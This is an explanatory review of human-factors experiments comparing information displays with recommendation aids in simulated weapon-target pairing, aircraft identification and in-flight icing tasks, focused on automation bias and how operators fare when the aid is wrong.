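# Information aids and recommendation aids in simulated sensor-to-shooter and missile retargeting tasks

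## Two kinds of aid for the same engagement decision

A weapon-target decision is the choice of which weapon should engage which target. Software can help an operator make it in two ways. *Information automation* gathers, filters, sorts or highlights the relevant data and leaves the choice to the operator. *Decision automation* ranks the possible engagements or recommends one of them. Since 1990, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have compared the two in laboratory simulations, many of them military. They have usually found that correct recommendations make decisions faster or more accurate, but that wrong ones can leave the operator worse off than information alone would. Researchers still dispute how widely this finding applies, particularly whether it holds for experienced operators.

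### One engagement, four displays

In an invented example, three enemy units are closing on a headquarters: a tank company, a rocket battery and a supply column. Three friendly artillery batteries, North, Centre and South, can each reach some of them. An officer at a console has sixty seconds to order one engagement, choosing an enemy unit and a battery from nine possible pairs. The best pair depends on how dangerous the enemy unit is, how close it is to the headquarters and to the battery, how many rounds the battery has left and how soon the battery can fire.

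With no aid, the officer has a map with symbols and a status page for each battery. All the numbers are there, but the officer has to find them, estimate the distances, and keep several values in mind while comparing them.

An information aid gathers and calculates the data the officer needs to compare the options. It puts the nine pairs into one table with distance, rounds and time to fire, greys out the pairs that are beyond range, and colours the enemy unit closest to the headquarters. It does not recommend a pair. Part of Palantir's Maven Smart System looks much like this. The US military uses the software in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which a user selects a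 target and compares the strike assets near it by time to strike, distance and fuel.

A ranked list shows the same nine pairs in order of merit, which the software calculates by weighing danger against the chance of a successful strike. "Centre on rocket battery" is at the top, but the officer may choose any pair. The last display shows only "Centre on rocket battery", though the officer can still refuse it and open the status pages. The officer gives the order under all four displays.

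The second and third displays are more alike than they look. A table that the software sorts by distance is still information automation, because distance is one consideration among several and the officer has to decide how much it matters. If the software sorts the same table by overall merit, it has already weighed those considerations. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) make the same distinction in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, where information automation may list possible courses of action but typically assigns no values to them.

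### Stages and levels

The vocabulary comes largely from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. They divided a task into four stages that a machine might support: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. In the invented case these are locating the units, working out distances and ranges, choosing the pair, and firing. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the US Army's THAAD missile-defence system as a fielded example, with fairly high automation of the first three stages and little of the fourth, so that a person keeps control over the launch. They group the first two stages as information automation and the last two as decision automation. In the four displays above, a recommendation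 aid differs from an information aid only at the third stage, since the officer orders the fire in every case.

How much of a stage the machine does is its level. For this the 2000 paper used a ten-point scale that goes back to Sheridan and William Verplank (1978). In paraphrase:

1. The computer gives no help, and the human makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
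3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one alternative.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then necessarily informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the human.

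The wording fits deciding and acting but barely covers how thoroughly a machine has filtered or combined data, so an information aid has no obvious place on the scale. The table below puts the displays on both scales and adds the labels from the 2007 battlefield experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, which also included a display of the three best options.

| Display | Stage the aid supports | Level on the ten-point scale | Label in the 2007 experiment |
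|---|---|---|---|
| Map and status pages only | None | 1 | – |
| Table of pairs, filtered and highlighted | Acquisition and analysis | 1, or 2 if the table counts as a set of alternatives | Information automation |
| Ranked list of all pairs | Decision selection | 2 | Low decision automation |
| Top three pairs | Decision selection | 3 | Medium decision automation |
| Single recommended pair | Decision selection | 4 | High decision automation |

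Read literally, the ten-point scale may give an unranked table and a ranked list the same number, even though ranking the options turns information into a recommendation. Authors also rate the same display differently. A single recommendation is level 4 of ten in the 2000 paper, level 3 in the 1978 list (where the computer suggests an option that the human need not follow), and "high" in the 2007 experiment.

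This matters for the design advice that came with the model. As Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo summarise it, designers can automate the first two stages to a very high level if the algorithms are highly reliable, but where lethality or safety is at stake they should keep decision automation "moderate", with the operator taking part in the process and making the final choice. On the ten-point scale a single recommendation at level 4 would seem to pass. By the labels of the 2007 experiment it would not. For this reason it is safer to describe what was on the screen than to quote a level. (Later researchers folded stage and level into one rank order, the degree of automation, in order to pool results from many studies.)

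### Two settings for the decision

"Sensor-to-shooter" is the military term for the chain that turns data about a target into fire on it. In *New Paths from Sensor to Shooter* (2017), Patrick Hew, an analyst at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, breaks the chain into four activities: measure, track, decide and act. People and machines can divide these activities in any way. An artillery observer with binoculars measures, tracks and decides, then calls a correction such as "Drop 200" to gunners who cannot see the target and only act. The crew of a strike aircraft may see the target and decide for themselves. A ship's Phalanx gun can do all four without a person. Hew equates "decide" with the third stage of the 2000 model and "act" with the fourth, but "measure" and "track" match the first two stages only loosely. Simulated sensor-to-shooter tasks usually isolate "decide" by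 giving the participant a map with the enemy units already on it and having them choose a pair against the clock. The military is interested in aids for this step mostly because a faster decision shortens the whole chain.

In-flight retargeting starts later, after launch. The Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile, has a satellite link through which a controller can send it to a new target. If an urgent target appears while several missiles are flying toward their own targets, the controller has to decide which missile to divert. That missile must have enough fuel to arrive in time and a warhead that suits the new target, and its original target will be left unhit or have to wait for another missile. Delay also leaves fewer feasible options, since every missile keeps flying and burning fuel. Here too, an aid could give information, by listing the missiles with their fuel and arrival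 times, or a recommendation, by naming the one to divert.

### Right advice, wrong advice and no advice

An operator and an aid can perform well or badly together in at least three situations, and a result from one does not apply to the others.

*Routine performance* is their joint speed and accuracy when the aid is correct. *Wrong-advice performance* is speed and accuracy on trials where the aid is running normally but its output is incorrect. For example, Centre might have reported by radio four minutes ago that it had fired nearly all its rounds. The report is in the message log, but the aid's database still shows a full load, so the software ranks Centre first and the display looks normal. *Return-to-manual performance* is how well the officer does the task unaided after the automation has stopped.

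The last two can both be called failures, but they make different demands on the officer. An officer whose screen has gone blank knows that the aid is gone and has to rely on unaided skill and situation awareness, meaning knowledge of the present state of the battle and of what is likely to happen next. An officer with a stale recommendation first has to notice that something is wrong, within the same sixty seconds.

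If the officer accepts the recommendation and never opens the log, psychologists would speak of *automation bias*, a term that Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka brought into the field in the 1990s. It means using an aid's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. When the bias leads someone to follow incorrect advice although evidence against it is available, the result is a *commission error*. (Its counterpart, the omission error, is a failure to respond because the aid raised no alarm.)

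Both terms describe how the person reached the decision, so a wrong choice alone does not show that either applies. The officer may have read the log and mistakenly judged that a few rounds would be enough. Or there may have been no log, so that nothing on the console contradicted the aid and even a careful officer would have chosen Centre. An experimenter who reports commission errors therefore has to show that participants had access to the raw data, meaning the underlying values they could use to check the aid, and preferably that they did not look at it. Automation bias can also occur with information aids. An officer who trusts the greying-out in the information table, without asking whether a greyed pair is really out of range, has also let the software's output replace a search.

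### Three comparisons

Suppose, with invented figures, that officers choose the right pair 80 percent of the time with no aid. With the information table, they choose the right pair 85 percent of the time when the table is correct and 80 percent when it is not. With a single recommendation, they do so 95 percent of the time when the recommendation is correct and 50 percent when it is not.

An experimenter can compare *an aid with no aid*. This shows whether the aid is worth having overall, and the answer depends on its reliability, the share of trials on which its output is correct. If *r* is the reliability, *a* the accuracy when the aid is right and *w* the accuracy when it is wrong, overall accuracy is

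*ra* + (1 − *r*)*w*.

At a reliability of 80 percent, the recommendation gives 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86 percent and the information table gives 84, both better than the unaided officer. At 60 percent reliability, the recommendation gives 77 percent, which is worse than no aid, and the table gives 83. The two break even at 75 percent reliability. An overall average can therefore favour the recommendation while hiding very poor results on the trials where it was wrong. The average also counts all errors equally, though few commanders would consider them equally serious.

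With the recommendation aid, the officer scores 95 when the advice is correct and 50 when it is incorrect, a drop of 45 points. The unaided officer scores 80, so 15 of those points are the lost benefit of correct advice and the other 30 are harm from incorrect advice. Without an unaided condition, researchers cannot divide the drop this way, and any aid that helps when it is correct will probably show a drop.

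Bad data can mislead people in any form, so neither comparison shows whether a wrong recommendation does more harm than wrong information. To find out, the experimenter has to make a third comparison, between an information aid and a recommendation aid when both are wrong (80 against 50 in the invented figures).

This comparison is also the hardest of the three to make fair. Participants should face the same engagements with access to the same raw data, and the two aids should be equally reliable. Their errors should also match, though it is less clear what counts as a match. Centre's stale ammunition count clearly qualifies, because the same false number feeds both displays. But if the information table misstates a single distance while the recommendation names the worst of the nine pairs, the recommendation will look more harmful partly because its error was bigger.

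### Pairing software in recent trials

Software that pairs weapons with targets has been in military trials for some years. Breaking Defense's *Army Tests New All Domain Kill Chain* describes a 2020 live-fire test in Germany in which a US Army program called SHOT computed the best match of weapons to targets, and commanders could accept or refuse it. In July 2025 the US Air Force ran DASH 2, a two-week trial in which seven teams wrote tools to choose the best available weapon system against an identified target. The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and 30 times as many options as crews working alone, with similar accuracy. One tool's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and a single change to the algorithm would have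 raised that above 90 percent. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), written by a reporter who watched part of the trial, describes battle managers seeing a ranked list, often with reasons, so these tools were decision automation. The final demonstrations compared crews with the tools to crews without them, which is the first of the three comparisons. Neither account of DASH 2 gives figures for what the crews did when the top recommendation was wrong.

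## Aircraft identification and in-flight icing: status displays against recommendations

Two experiments compared information with recommendations before anyone did so for weapon-target pairs. William Crocoll and Bruce Coury published the first, on identifying aircraft, in 1990. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder published the second, on flying with ice on the airframe, in 2001. Both experiments compared *status* information, which describes the situation, with a *recommendation* or *command*, which names the response. The two kinds of aid correspond to information automation and decision automation. Both experiments also had an unaided group, so they allow all three comparisons described earlier.

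### Identifying aircraft with status information, a recommendation or both

In *Status or Recommendation* (1990), Crocoll and Coury had participants identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. One group received status information about the aircraft, a second received a recommendation, a third received both, and a fourth worked without an aid. The decision aid was sometimes wrong.

Correct output helped whether participants had status information, a recommendation, or both. Wrong output did the least harm to the group that had only status information.

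The combined group matters most for design. The status and recommendation groups differed in two ways, since only the first had the information and only the second had the advice. The combined group had everything the status group had plus the recommendation, so the recommendation must account for its poorer performance, unless the groups happened to differ in ability. This result counts against the idea that designers can get the benefits of both aids by printing the evidence beside the advice.

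The reason the information did not protect them is less clear. If the status information was correct when the recommendation was wrong, participants had evidence against the advice on the same screen but made too little use of it, as expected under automation bias. If a single misidentification fed both parts of the display, the two were wrong in agreement, and even participants who read everything could have caught the error only from other evidence about the aircraft.

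A targeting aid could fail in either way. In the invented artillery case, a mistake in the formula that ranks the pairs would corrupt only the recommendation, and showing the data beside it would give the officer a chance to catch the mistake. It would do nothing about Centre's stale ammunition count. (Researchers have returned to combined displays since, and *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) used the same four-way split for pilots deciding where to divert.)

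### Ice on the wing or on the tail

Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall, and the two stalls require nearly opposite responses. When the wing stalls, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. The tailplane normally pushes the tail down to balance the aircraft, so when it stalls, the nose drops and the pilot has to pull back and retract the flaps. A pilot who mistakes one stall for the other is likely to make it worse, and on approach this happens close to the ground.

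Pilots have little information for diagnosing icing in flight. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a research programme to build an aid for this diagnosis. Sarter led the work on displays. The team sent 6,407 questionnaires to pilots at nine regional airlines and got 386 back. Of those who replied, 93 percent said that looking for ice was their main way of detecting and diagnosing it, but a pilot cannot always see the tailplane from the cockpit. The replies also revealed gaps and misconceptions in pilots' knowledge of icing, though the 6 percent response rate makes it hard to say how common these were.

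The planned aid would estimate the effect of ice from how the aircraft was flying. A status display would support diagnosis by showing where the ice was, and a command display would recommend what to do.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested the two displays with 27 commercial pilots. Nine used the status display, nine used the command display and nine used neither. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving-base simulator, eight with wing ice, eight with tailplane ice and four with no ice. The aid was 70 percent reliable, so a pilot with a display would see about six wrong ones in 20 approaches. Besides the aid's accuracy, the experimenters varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

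The simulator had a moving base and reproduced physical symptoms of icing, such as shaking in the airframe or controls, which pilots could use to check the aid. Shaking in the controls suggests ice on the tailplane, and shaking in the airframe suggests ice on the wing. But these cues were brief and ambiguous, and pilots had to interpret them while flying the approach.

Both displays improved the pilots' handling of the ice when the output was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid. The gap was especially large for the command display and for unfamiliar icing.

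Bragg and colleagues chart pilot stall rates of 30 percent without an aid, 18 percent with an accurate aid, and 89 percent with an inaccurate one. Compared with no aid, accurate advice lowered the rate by 12 percentage points and inaccurate advice raised it by 59, so most of the difference between them came from the harm done by wrong advice rather than the lost benefit of correct advice.

At 70 percent reliability, these rates average to a stall in about 39 percent of cases, which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83 percent of the time to break even. This arithmetic assumes that the charted rates apply evenly across the approaches.

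### Was wrong information much safer than a wrong command?

The icing experiment compares status errors with recommendation errors more fairly than most experiments do. The ice had two possible locations, each with one proper response, so a display that wrongly reads "tail" contains the same mistake as a mistaken command to recover from a tailplane stall.

But this also makes the status display unusually close to a recommendation. A pilot who believes the ice is on the tail and knows the procedure has almost nothing left to decide, so it is not surprising that wrong status information did serious harm.

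The stall figures suggest how much harm inaccurate status information did. The chart has a single bar for inaccurate output that combines the two displays. If that bar weights the two groups equally, the status group must have stalled in at least 78 percent of its cases, because the command group cannot have stalled in more than 100 percent. Wrong status information would then have raised the stall rate by at least 48 points over flying unaided, while the two displays could have differed by at most 22 points. On this measure, believing a false diagnosis would have done more damage than the further step from diagnosis to command. Sarter and Schroeder did find the command display more harmful when it was wrong, but their result does not show that an information aid is harmless when it fails.

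The unaided pilots clearly did better than the status group on the approaches where the aid was wrong. It is harder to tell whether the status display helped overall, because the combined stall rates for all 20 approaches are compatible with the status group having stalled either more or less often than the unaided pilots.

Sources also disagree about what the command group saw. Bragg and colleagues report that the status group received the location of the ice and the command group received the appropriate response, but a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey describes the command display as giving the location too. If the command group received only the response, its pilots had advice without the status information, as Crocoll and Coury's recommendation-only group did. If it received both, the groups differed only in the recommendation, and the experiment comes closer to repeating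 the 1990 result for the combined display.

Each group had nine pilots, so a few who were unusually good or bad at handling ice could shift the group's average. Repeated approaches improve the estimate of each pilot's performance, but the groups are still small. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate output is more reliable because the same pilots experienced both.

### The advice to prefer status displays

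Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk domains unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable. They argued that a status display's benefits were more robust and that it seemed less vulnerable to automation bias.

Requiring perfect reliability is stricter than the average stall rate justifies. If an aid is right 95 percent of the time, and pilots stall in 18 percent of those cases, they would stall in about 22 percent of all cases even if every wrong output led to a stall. That is still fewer than without an aid. This supports having some aid but does not show which of the two displays is better. To choose between them, a designer needs to compare how much more the command display helps when it is right with how much more harm it does when it is wrong. Requiring perfect reliability makes more sense if the aim is to avoid the worst cases,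 even if the average stall rate is higher as a result. That may well be the right priority on an approach to landing, but it is a judgement about risk that the experiment could not establish.

Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, gave more conditional advice a year later. They thought a command display might be better when a pilot has to respond to an urgent problem such as a stall, even if it sometimes leads to a wrong action. They favoured a status display when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or when the pilot has time to think.

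These conditions can occur together. A stall on approach is urgent and the wrong recovery can be fatal, so the urgency favours a command display while the risk of a fatal error favours a status display. An engagement decision with a sixty-second limit has the same problem. The advice works only when urgency and severity don't occur together, or when someone has decided which matters more.

### From two possible answers to many

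In both experiments, the correct answer was a fact that did not depend on anyone's priorities, either the aircraft's identity or whether ice was on the wing, on the tail or absent. By contrast, an officer choosing among nine weapon-target pairs can accept all the data an aid uses and still prefer a different pair from the one it recommends. Some recommendations that an experimenter scores as wrong might therefore be defensible under other priorities.

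Wrong information probably also has a different effect when there are more options. A false "tail" reading leads directly to the wrong recovery, but a false distance in a table of nine pairs may not change which pair looks best, or may lead the officer to one that is nearly as good. So when the aid is wrong, a status display could well outperform a recommendation by more in a targeting task than it did in the icing simulator. It could also fall further behind when the aid is correct, because the officer still has to compare the pairs, while the icing pilot only had to recall a procedure.

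Each study tested only one form of recommendation, and neither included a ranked list or a short list of the best options, so they cannot show whether harm increases gradually as an aid narrows the choice. In the icing study, every aided pilot had an aid that was wrong in three cases out of ten. Pilots have more reason to stay wary of such an aid than of one that fails once in fifty approaches, so the rarer failures could be harder to catch.

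The icing participants were professional pilots, so the result is hard to attribute to students not taking the task seriously. However, the survey suggests that many working pilots are less skilled at diagnosing ice than at flying. Officers who select weapons professionally might be better able to question a bad recommendation, provided the console shows them information to check it against.

Pilots also get feedback that an officer may not. If the first response to icing makes the aircraft behave worse, the pilot may have time to reverse it. In a later experiment, reported in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found that pilots reversed their first response more often when the display kept them updated on the system's confidence. An officer who has ordered a battery to fire at the wrong unit usually cannot take the order back.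 Rovira and colleagues made the comparison for that kind of decision in a sensor-to-shooter simulation, with many possible pairs and several forms of recommendation.

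## The sensor-to-shooter experiments of Rovira and Parasuraman

Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman published their experiment in the journal *Human Factors* in 2007. Eighteen participants chose weapon-target pairs with no aid, an information aid and three forms of recommendation aid. The aids were correct 80 or 60 percent of the time.

Rovira and Parasuraman had already compared the two kinds of aid in a 2002 conference paper with Zinni, *Effects of Information and Decision Automation on Multi-Task Performance*, which dealt with people doing several tasks at once, as console operators usually do. Other tasks leave less time and attention for checking an aid. In the 2007 experiment, participants again had a secondary task alongside the targeting decisions.

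### One trial

In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe the screen, which had three windows. One was a two-dimensional map with enemy units in red, friendly battalions in yellow, friendly artillery in green and a headquarters in blue. In the task window, the participant saw the aid's output and entered a choice. The third window was a communications module, which presumably carried the secondary task. On each trial, the participant had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it.

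A later experiment with the same simulation gives the rules in more detail. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, tested 100 people to see whether variants of a gene went with a tendency to follow wrong advice. Their version had no communications window, and other details may also have changed since 2007, but the map and the four kinds of unit were the same. It showed three enemy units, three battalions, six artillery units and the headquarters. Participants had ten seconds to choose. The researchers had consulted military experts on the criteria, which were roughly these:

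1. Only artillery can engage an enemy unit.
2. The enemy unit must be within 20 km of the artillery unit.
3. The friendly unit closest to an enemy unit has priority.
4. If two distances are equal, the unit closer to headquarters takes precedence.

Suppose that enemy unit E3 is 4 km from a battalion but 13 km from the nearest artillery. Artillery unit A3 is 9 km from both E1 and E2, and no other artillery is that close to any enemy. A hasty participant might send the battalion against E3, which the first rule forbids. The shortest permitted distance is 9 km, but E1 and E2 are tied at that distance, so the participant must choose the one closer to headquarters. If E2 is 22 km from headquarters and E1 is 31 km away, the correct choice is to engage E2 with A3.

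Six artillery units and three enemy units make 18 pairs, so a participant who considered every pair would have about half a second for each. Most people can probably rule out the distant pairs at a glance and spend the time on two or three close ones.

The rules determine the correct choice in every case, so a recommendation that breaks them is wrong whatever the participant's own priorities. This makes scoring unambiguous, but it also removes most of what makes such decisions hard. The participant does not have to weigh ammunition against urgency or one kind of threat against another, and distances on a map determine what counts as "most dangerous."

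The scoring was also all or nothing, at least in 2012. A participant who picked E1 and A3 in the example would have missed only the tie-break, but the error would count the same as sending artillery against a unit far out of range. Accuracy therefore measures how often people picked the best pair, but not how bad their other choices were.

### The aids and their failures

The information aid listed possible pairs with data such as the distance between the two units and the distance to headquarters, and left the participant to compare them. Under the rules above, this is easy once the distances are listed, since the participant only has to find the smallest one and check for a tie.

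The three decision aids applied the rules for the participant. Low decision automation ranked all possible pairs by priority, medium gave the top three, and high gave only the best one. The participant could always choose another pair.

When the advice is wrong, the three formats differ in whether they still show the correct pair. A ranked list of all possible pairs shows it below the top. A single recommendation leaves it out, so the participant has to find it on the map. A list of three includes it only if it is ranked second or third.

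Whichever aid they had, participants could see the units' positions on the map, but they had to estimate distances from these raw data by eye. In the 2012 version, an "Information" button displayed the distances between the recommended enemy unit, the recommended artillery unit and headquarters. Participants could use these distances to detect a recommendation that was out of range, but not to tell whether another pair was closer, because the button gave no distances for other pairs.

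The aids were correct on 80 percent of trials at the higher reliability level and 60 percent at the lower. Earlier comparisons, including the two on aircraft identification and icing, had kept reliability fixed. Rovira and colleagues varied it to see whether people adjusted to a less reliable aid, and to compare their results with research on complacency, meaning too little monitoring of automation that usually works.

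### Correct and incorrect advice

Correct advice made engagement decisions more accurate. The benefit was greater with decision automation than with information automation, and it grew as the decision aid narrowed its advice from a ranked list to the top three pairs to the single best pair. Correct decision aids also made decisions significantly faster, which is what the military wants from them.

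When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply under all three decision aids, but Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report no such fall under the information aid. They say this difference confirms Crocoll and Coury's result with aircraft identification, in a more realistic task and across several forms of recommendation.

The result for the ranked list is the most informative, because that list always contained the correct pair. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that people with a decision aid may stop looking for alternatives it doesn't provide. This could explain the errors with a single recommendation, but not those with the full list, which left no other alternatives to look for. Putting the wrong pair at the top was apparently enough to mislead people. Designers who offer a ranked list to keep the operator's options open can't rely on it to prevent this error.

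It is less clear whether the harm increased with the level of decision automation, although later authors have sometimes described the evidence that way. catlab's *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (2016), the abstract of a later study by Rovira and researchers at Clemson University, refers to harm from incorrect automation "particularly as degrees of automation increased". The 2007 experiment supports this for the step from information to recommendation. For the steps from a ranked list to a single pair, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a rising benefit when the advice was correct and a drastic fall at all three levels when it was wrong, but they do not say that the fall grew with each level.

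Even if performance fell further with the single recommendation than with other aids when the aid was wrong, that would not prove the recommendation did more harm. It helps most when it is correct, so losing that benefit would by itself produce a larger fall.

The 2007 paper's abstract also lists secondary-task performance, mental workload, trust and self-confidence among the measures, but gives no results for them. Those results would help to explain the main result. For instance, if participants with a decision aid did better on the secondary task, they might have been using time they saved on the targeting decision, including time they could have spent checking the advice.

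### Reliability and learned reliance

The difference between the two kinds of aid depended on how reliable they were. According to the abstract, wrong advice at the higher reliability reduced accuracy more under the three decision aids than under the information aid. At the lower reliability, performance suffered under both kinds of aid. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo omit the information aid's effect at the lower reliability and write that only decision automation harmed performance, though they add that the effect was weaker at 60 percent.

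They attribute the pattern to reliance. People learn to stop checking an aid that is usually right, so they are less likely to catch its rare errors, whereas they learn to be careful with one that is wrong two times in five. Each failure of the more reliable aid can therefore do more damage.

A simple model shows what this explanation predicts. Suppose a participant follows the advice without weighing it on a share *u* of trials, and on the other trials works out the answer with accuracy *s*. Then

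accuracy with correct advice = *u* + (1 − *u*)*s*

accuracy with wrong advice = (1 − *u*)*s*

In this model, the drop in accuracy from correct to wrong advice equals *u*, the share of trials on which the participant followed the aid without thinking. If people learn to rely less on a poor aid, this drop should be smaller at 60 percent reliability than at 80 percent.

That explanation fits the decision aids, if they harmed performance less when wrong at the lower reliability. It does not explain why the information aid harmed performance when wrong at 60 percent reliability but showed no such effect at 80, because people should have trusted the less reliable list less and so been misled by it less often.

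One possible reason is that, in blocks of the same length, an aid that is 60 percent reliable is wrong on twice as many trials as one that is 80 percent reliable. Having more trials where the aid is wrong gives a steadier estimate of how people perform on them, so a drop in performance was easier to detect at 60 percent. The information aid may have caused a similar drop at 80 percent that was too small to detect.

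Participants may also have reacted to a poor list by checking its numbers against the map, which could lead to rushed choices when time was short. But they could not know beforehand when the list would be wrong, so the extra checking should have hurt their performance when it was correct as well. Checking would therefore better explain poor performance with the list overall than a further drop when it was wrong.

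To learn how much to rely on an aid, people also have to find out how reliable it is. In the 2012 version, a new map replaced the old one as soon as the participant responded, and the researchers told participants only that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable. Participants could therefore learn of an error only by noticing it themselves, and someone who never checked could not have told an 80 percent reliable aid from a 60 percent reliable one. If the 2007 procedure was similar, the effect of reliability suggests that participants were catching at least some of the errors. Without feedback, someone who starts out trusting the aid may also keep trusting it because they miss the errors that would change their mind.

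### The same task with 100 participants

The 2012 experiment had no information-aid condition, so it cannot repeat the main comparison. It does give figures for nearly the same task, both with a single recommendation and with no aid.

Participants first practised without the aid in a block of 20 trials, and anyone who got less than 70 percent correct did a second block. They then did 50 trials unaided, 50 with advice that was always correct, and 200 with advice that was correct 80 percent of the time, so each person saw 40 wrong recommendations.

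The researchers chose the 100 participants from 795 people by genotype, to form two groups of 50. One group had gene variants associated with low activity of an enzyme that converts dopamine into norepinephrine, and the other had variants associated with high activity. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, with the average of the two groups in the last column.

| Condition | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity | Average |
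|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 83.9 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Aid always correct | 94.0 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| 80 percent reliable, correct advice | 90.8 | 90.6 | 90.7 |
| 80 percent reliable, wrong advice | 86.5 | 75.4 | 81.0 |
| 80 percent reliable, all trials | 89.9 | 87.6 | 88.8 |

Participants were significantly more accurate when the aid's advice was correct than when it was wrong (F(1, 98) = 158.78, p < .0001), but the difference was much smaller than in the icing experiment. Accuracy fell by about 10 points on average with wrong advice. Roughly 7.5 of those points were the lost benefit of correct advice, and only about 2 were harm compared with having no aid. Across all 200 trials, participants did better with the imperfect aid than without it. They also exceeded the 80 percent accuracy they would have had by always following the aid, so they must have corrected some of its errors.

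The measured harm from wrong advice is probably an underestimate. Everyone did the unaided trials first, then 50 trials with advice that was always correct, and received wrong advice only in the 200 trials after that. The low-activity group was 2.6 points more accurate with wrong advice than with none. Wrong advice is unlikely to improve anyone's judgement, so practice is a better explanation. If the researchers had tested unaided performance again at the end, the baseline would probably have been higher and the measured harm greater.

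Under the model above, the high-activity group followed the advice without weighing it on about 15 percent of trials, and the low-activity group on about 4 percent. These figures are rough because a recommendation can also sway people who weigh it, but they suggest that participants were much less passive than "uncritically following" implies.

Some of the wrong choices on wrong-advice trials were presumably ordinary mistakes rather than commission errors, since participants got about 17 percent of the maps wrong with no advice. Researchers can separate the two by counting how often participants chose the pair that the aid recommended, but they cannot get this count from the accuracy figures alone.

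Participants almost never pressed the "Information" button while the aid was always correct. In the 80 percent block, they seldom pressed it when the advice was correct and did so more often when the advice was wrong. The button was supposed to be how they found out that the advice was wrong, but they must have noticed a problem already, most likely by glancing at the map, and pressed the button to confirm it. The map was therefore the more important check, and button presses reflect only some of the checking. Participants also took longer over wrong advice than over correct advice, as they would if they had noticed the conflict and had to resolve it.

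The low-activity group pressed the button on wrong trials more than twice as often as the high-activity group and reported less trust in the aid. Across all participants, trust and checking had a correlation of −0.64. Because participants rated their trust after each block, the correlation could mean that doubt led them to check or that checking exposed errors and made them doubt the aid.

Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the gene helps identify people who are less prone to automation bias, but said the result needed replication in bigger samples. Results that link a single gene to behaviour have often failed to replicate. The variation between people is more useful for the design of aids. The groups performed almost identically with correct advice but differed by 11 points with wrong advice, so a test with a working aid would not have revealed who was likely to be misled by a faulty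 one.

### Were the failed aids equally misleading?

A wrong recommendation always names a wrong pair, but a wrong number in a list may not change which pair looks best. In the example with E2 and A3, if the list gives the distance from E3 to its nearest artillery as 15 km instead of 13, E2 and A3 still look best. But if the list gives 7 km, E3 looks like the right target, and a participant who trusts the numbers will make the same error as one who follows a wrong recommendation.

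The errors would match only if the false data on each wrong trial made one particular wrong pair look best and the decision aids recommended that same pair. The main result depends on how the list was wrong, but neither the abstract nor the account by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo specifies this.

The information aid's failures may have been easier to overcome. The aid apparently improved accuracy when it was correct, so participants must have been using its numbers. If those numbers had regularly made the wrong pair look best when the aid was wrong, at least some participants should have chosen that pair. It is therefore surprising that the aid's errors did not hurt performance at all at 80 percent reliability. Either many of the false numbers still made the correct pair look best, or participants were very good at checking the list against the map in the time they had, or the experiment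 had too few wrong trials to detect an effect.

Participants may well have been better at catching errors in the list. To use it, they had to compare several pairs, and a false distance of 7 km might look strange if the two units were far apart on the map. With a single recommendation, they could answer without looking at the map. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo explain the advantage of information automation this way, because the operator still has to judge the value of each option and the raw data stay in view.

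But that explanation combines two differences between the aids, because the information aid both made people do the comparison themselves and showed them the distances. If the decision aids left the distances out, as the remark about raw data implies, part of the drop in performance with them may have come from the missing data rather than the advice. Crocoll and Coury could separate these effects because one of their groups had both status information and a recommendation. The 2007 experiment had no such condition, though Rovira returned to the question with a reconnaissance task in 2014.

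### Eighteen participants and many failures

Eighteen participants is a small number for an experiment with four aids and two levels of reliability. If different people worked at each level, each group had only about nine, the same as in the icing experiment. If everyone worked at both, what they learned about the aid at one level could have affected how they treated it at the other. The abstract does not indicate which design the researchers used, and the choice matters most for the interaction, which compares the two levels.

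The 2012 results also show how much the average can depend on who takes part. A few unusually trusting people in a group of 18 could produce a large average drop in performance, while a more sceptical group could show almost none. If the same people used every aid, the mix of people would not explain the difference between information and recommendations, but another group might show a larger or smaller difference.

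The small number of trials on which the aid is wrong further limits precision. If each aid had a block of 50 trials, a plausible length, a participant would see ten wrong outputs at 80 percent reliability and 20 at 60 percent. With only ten such trials, one lucky or careless choice changes that person's score on them by ten percentage points.

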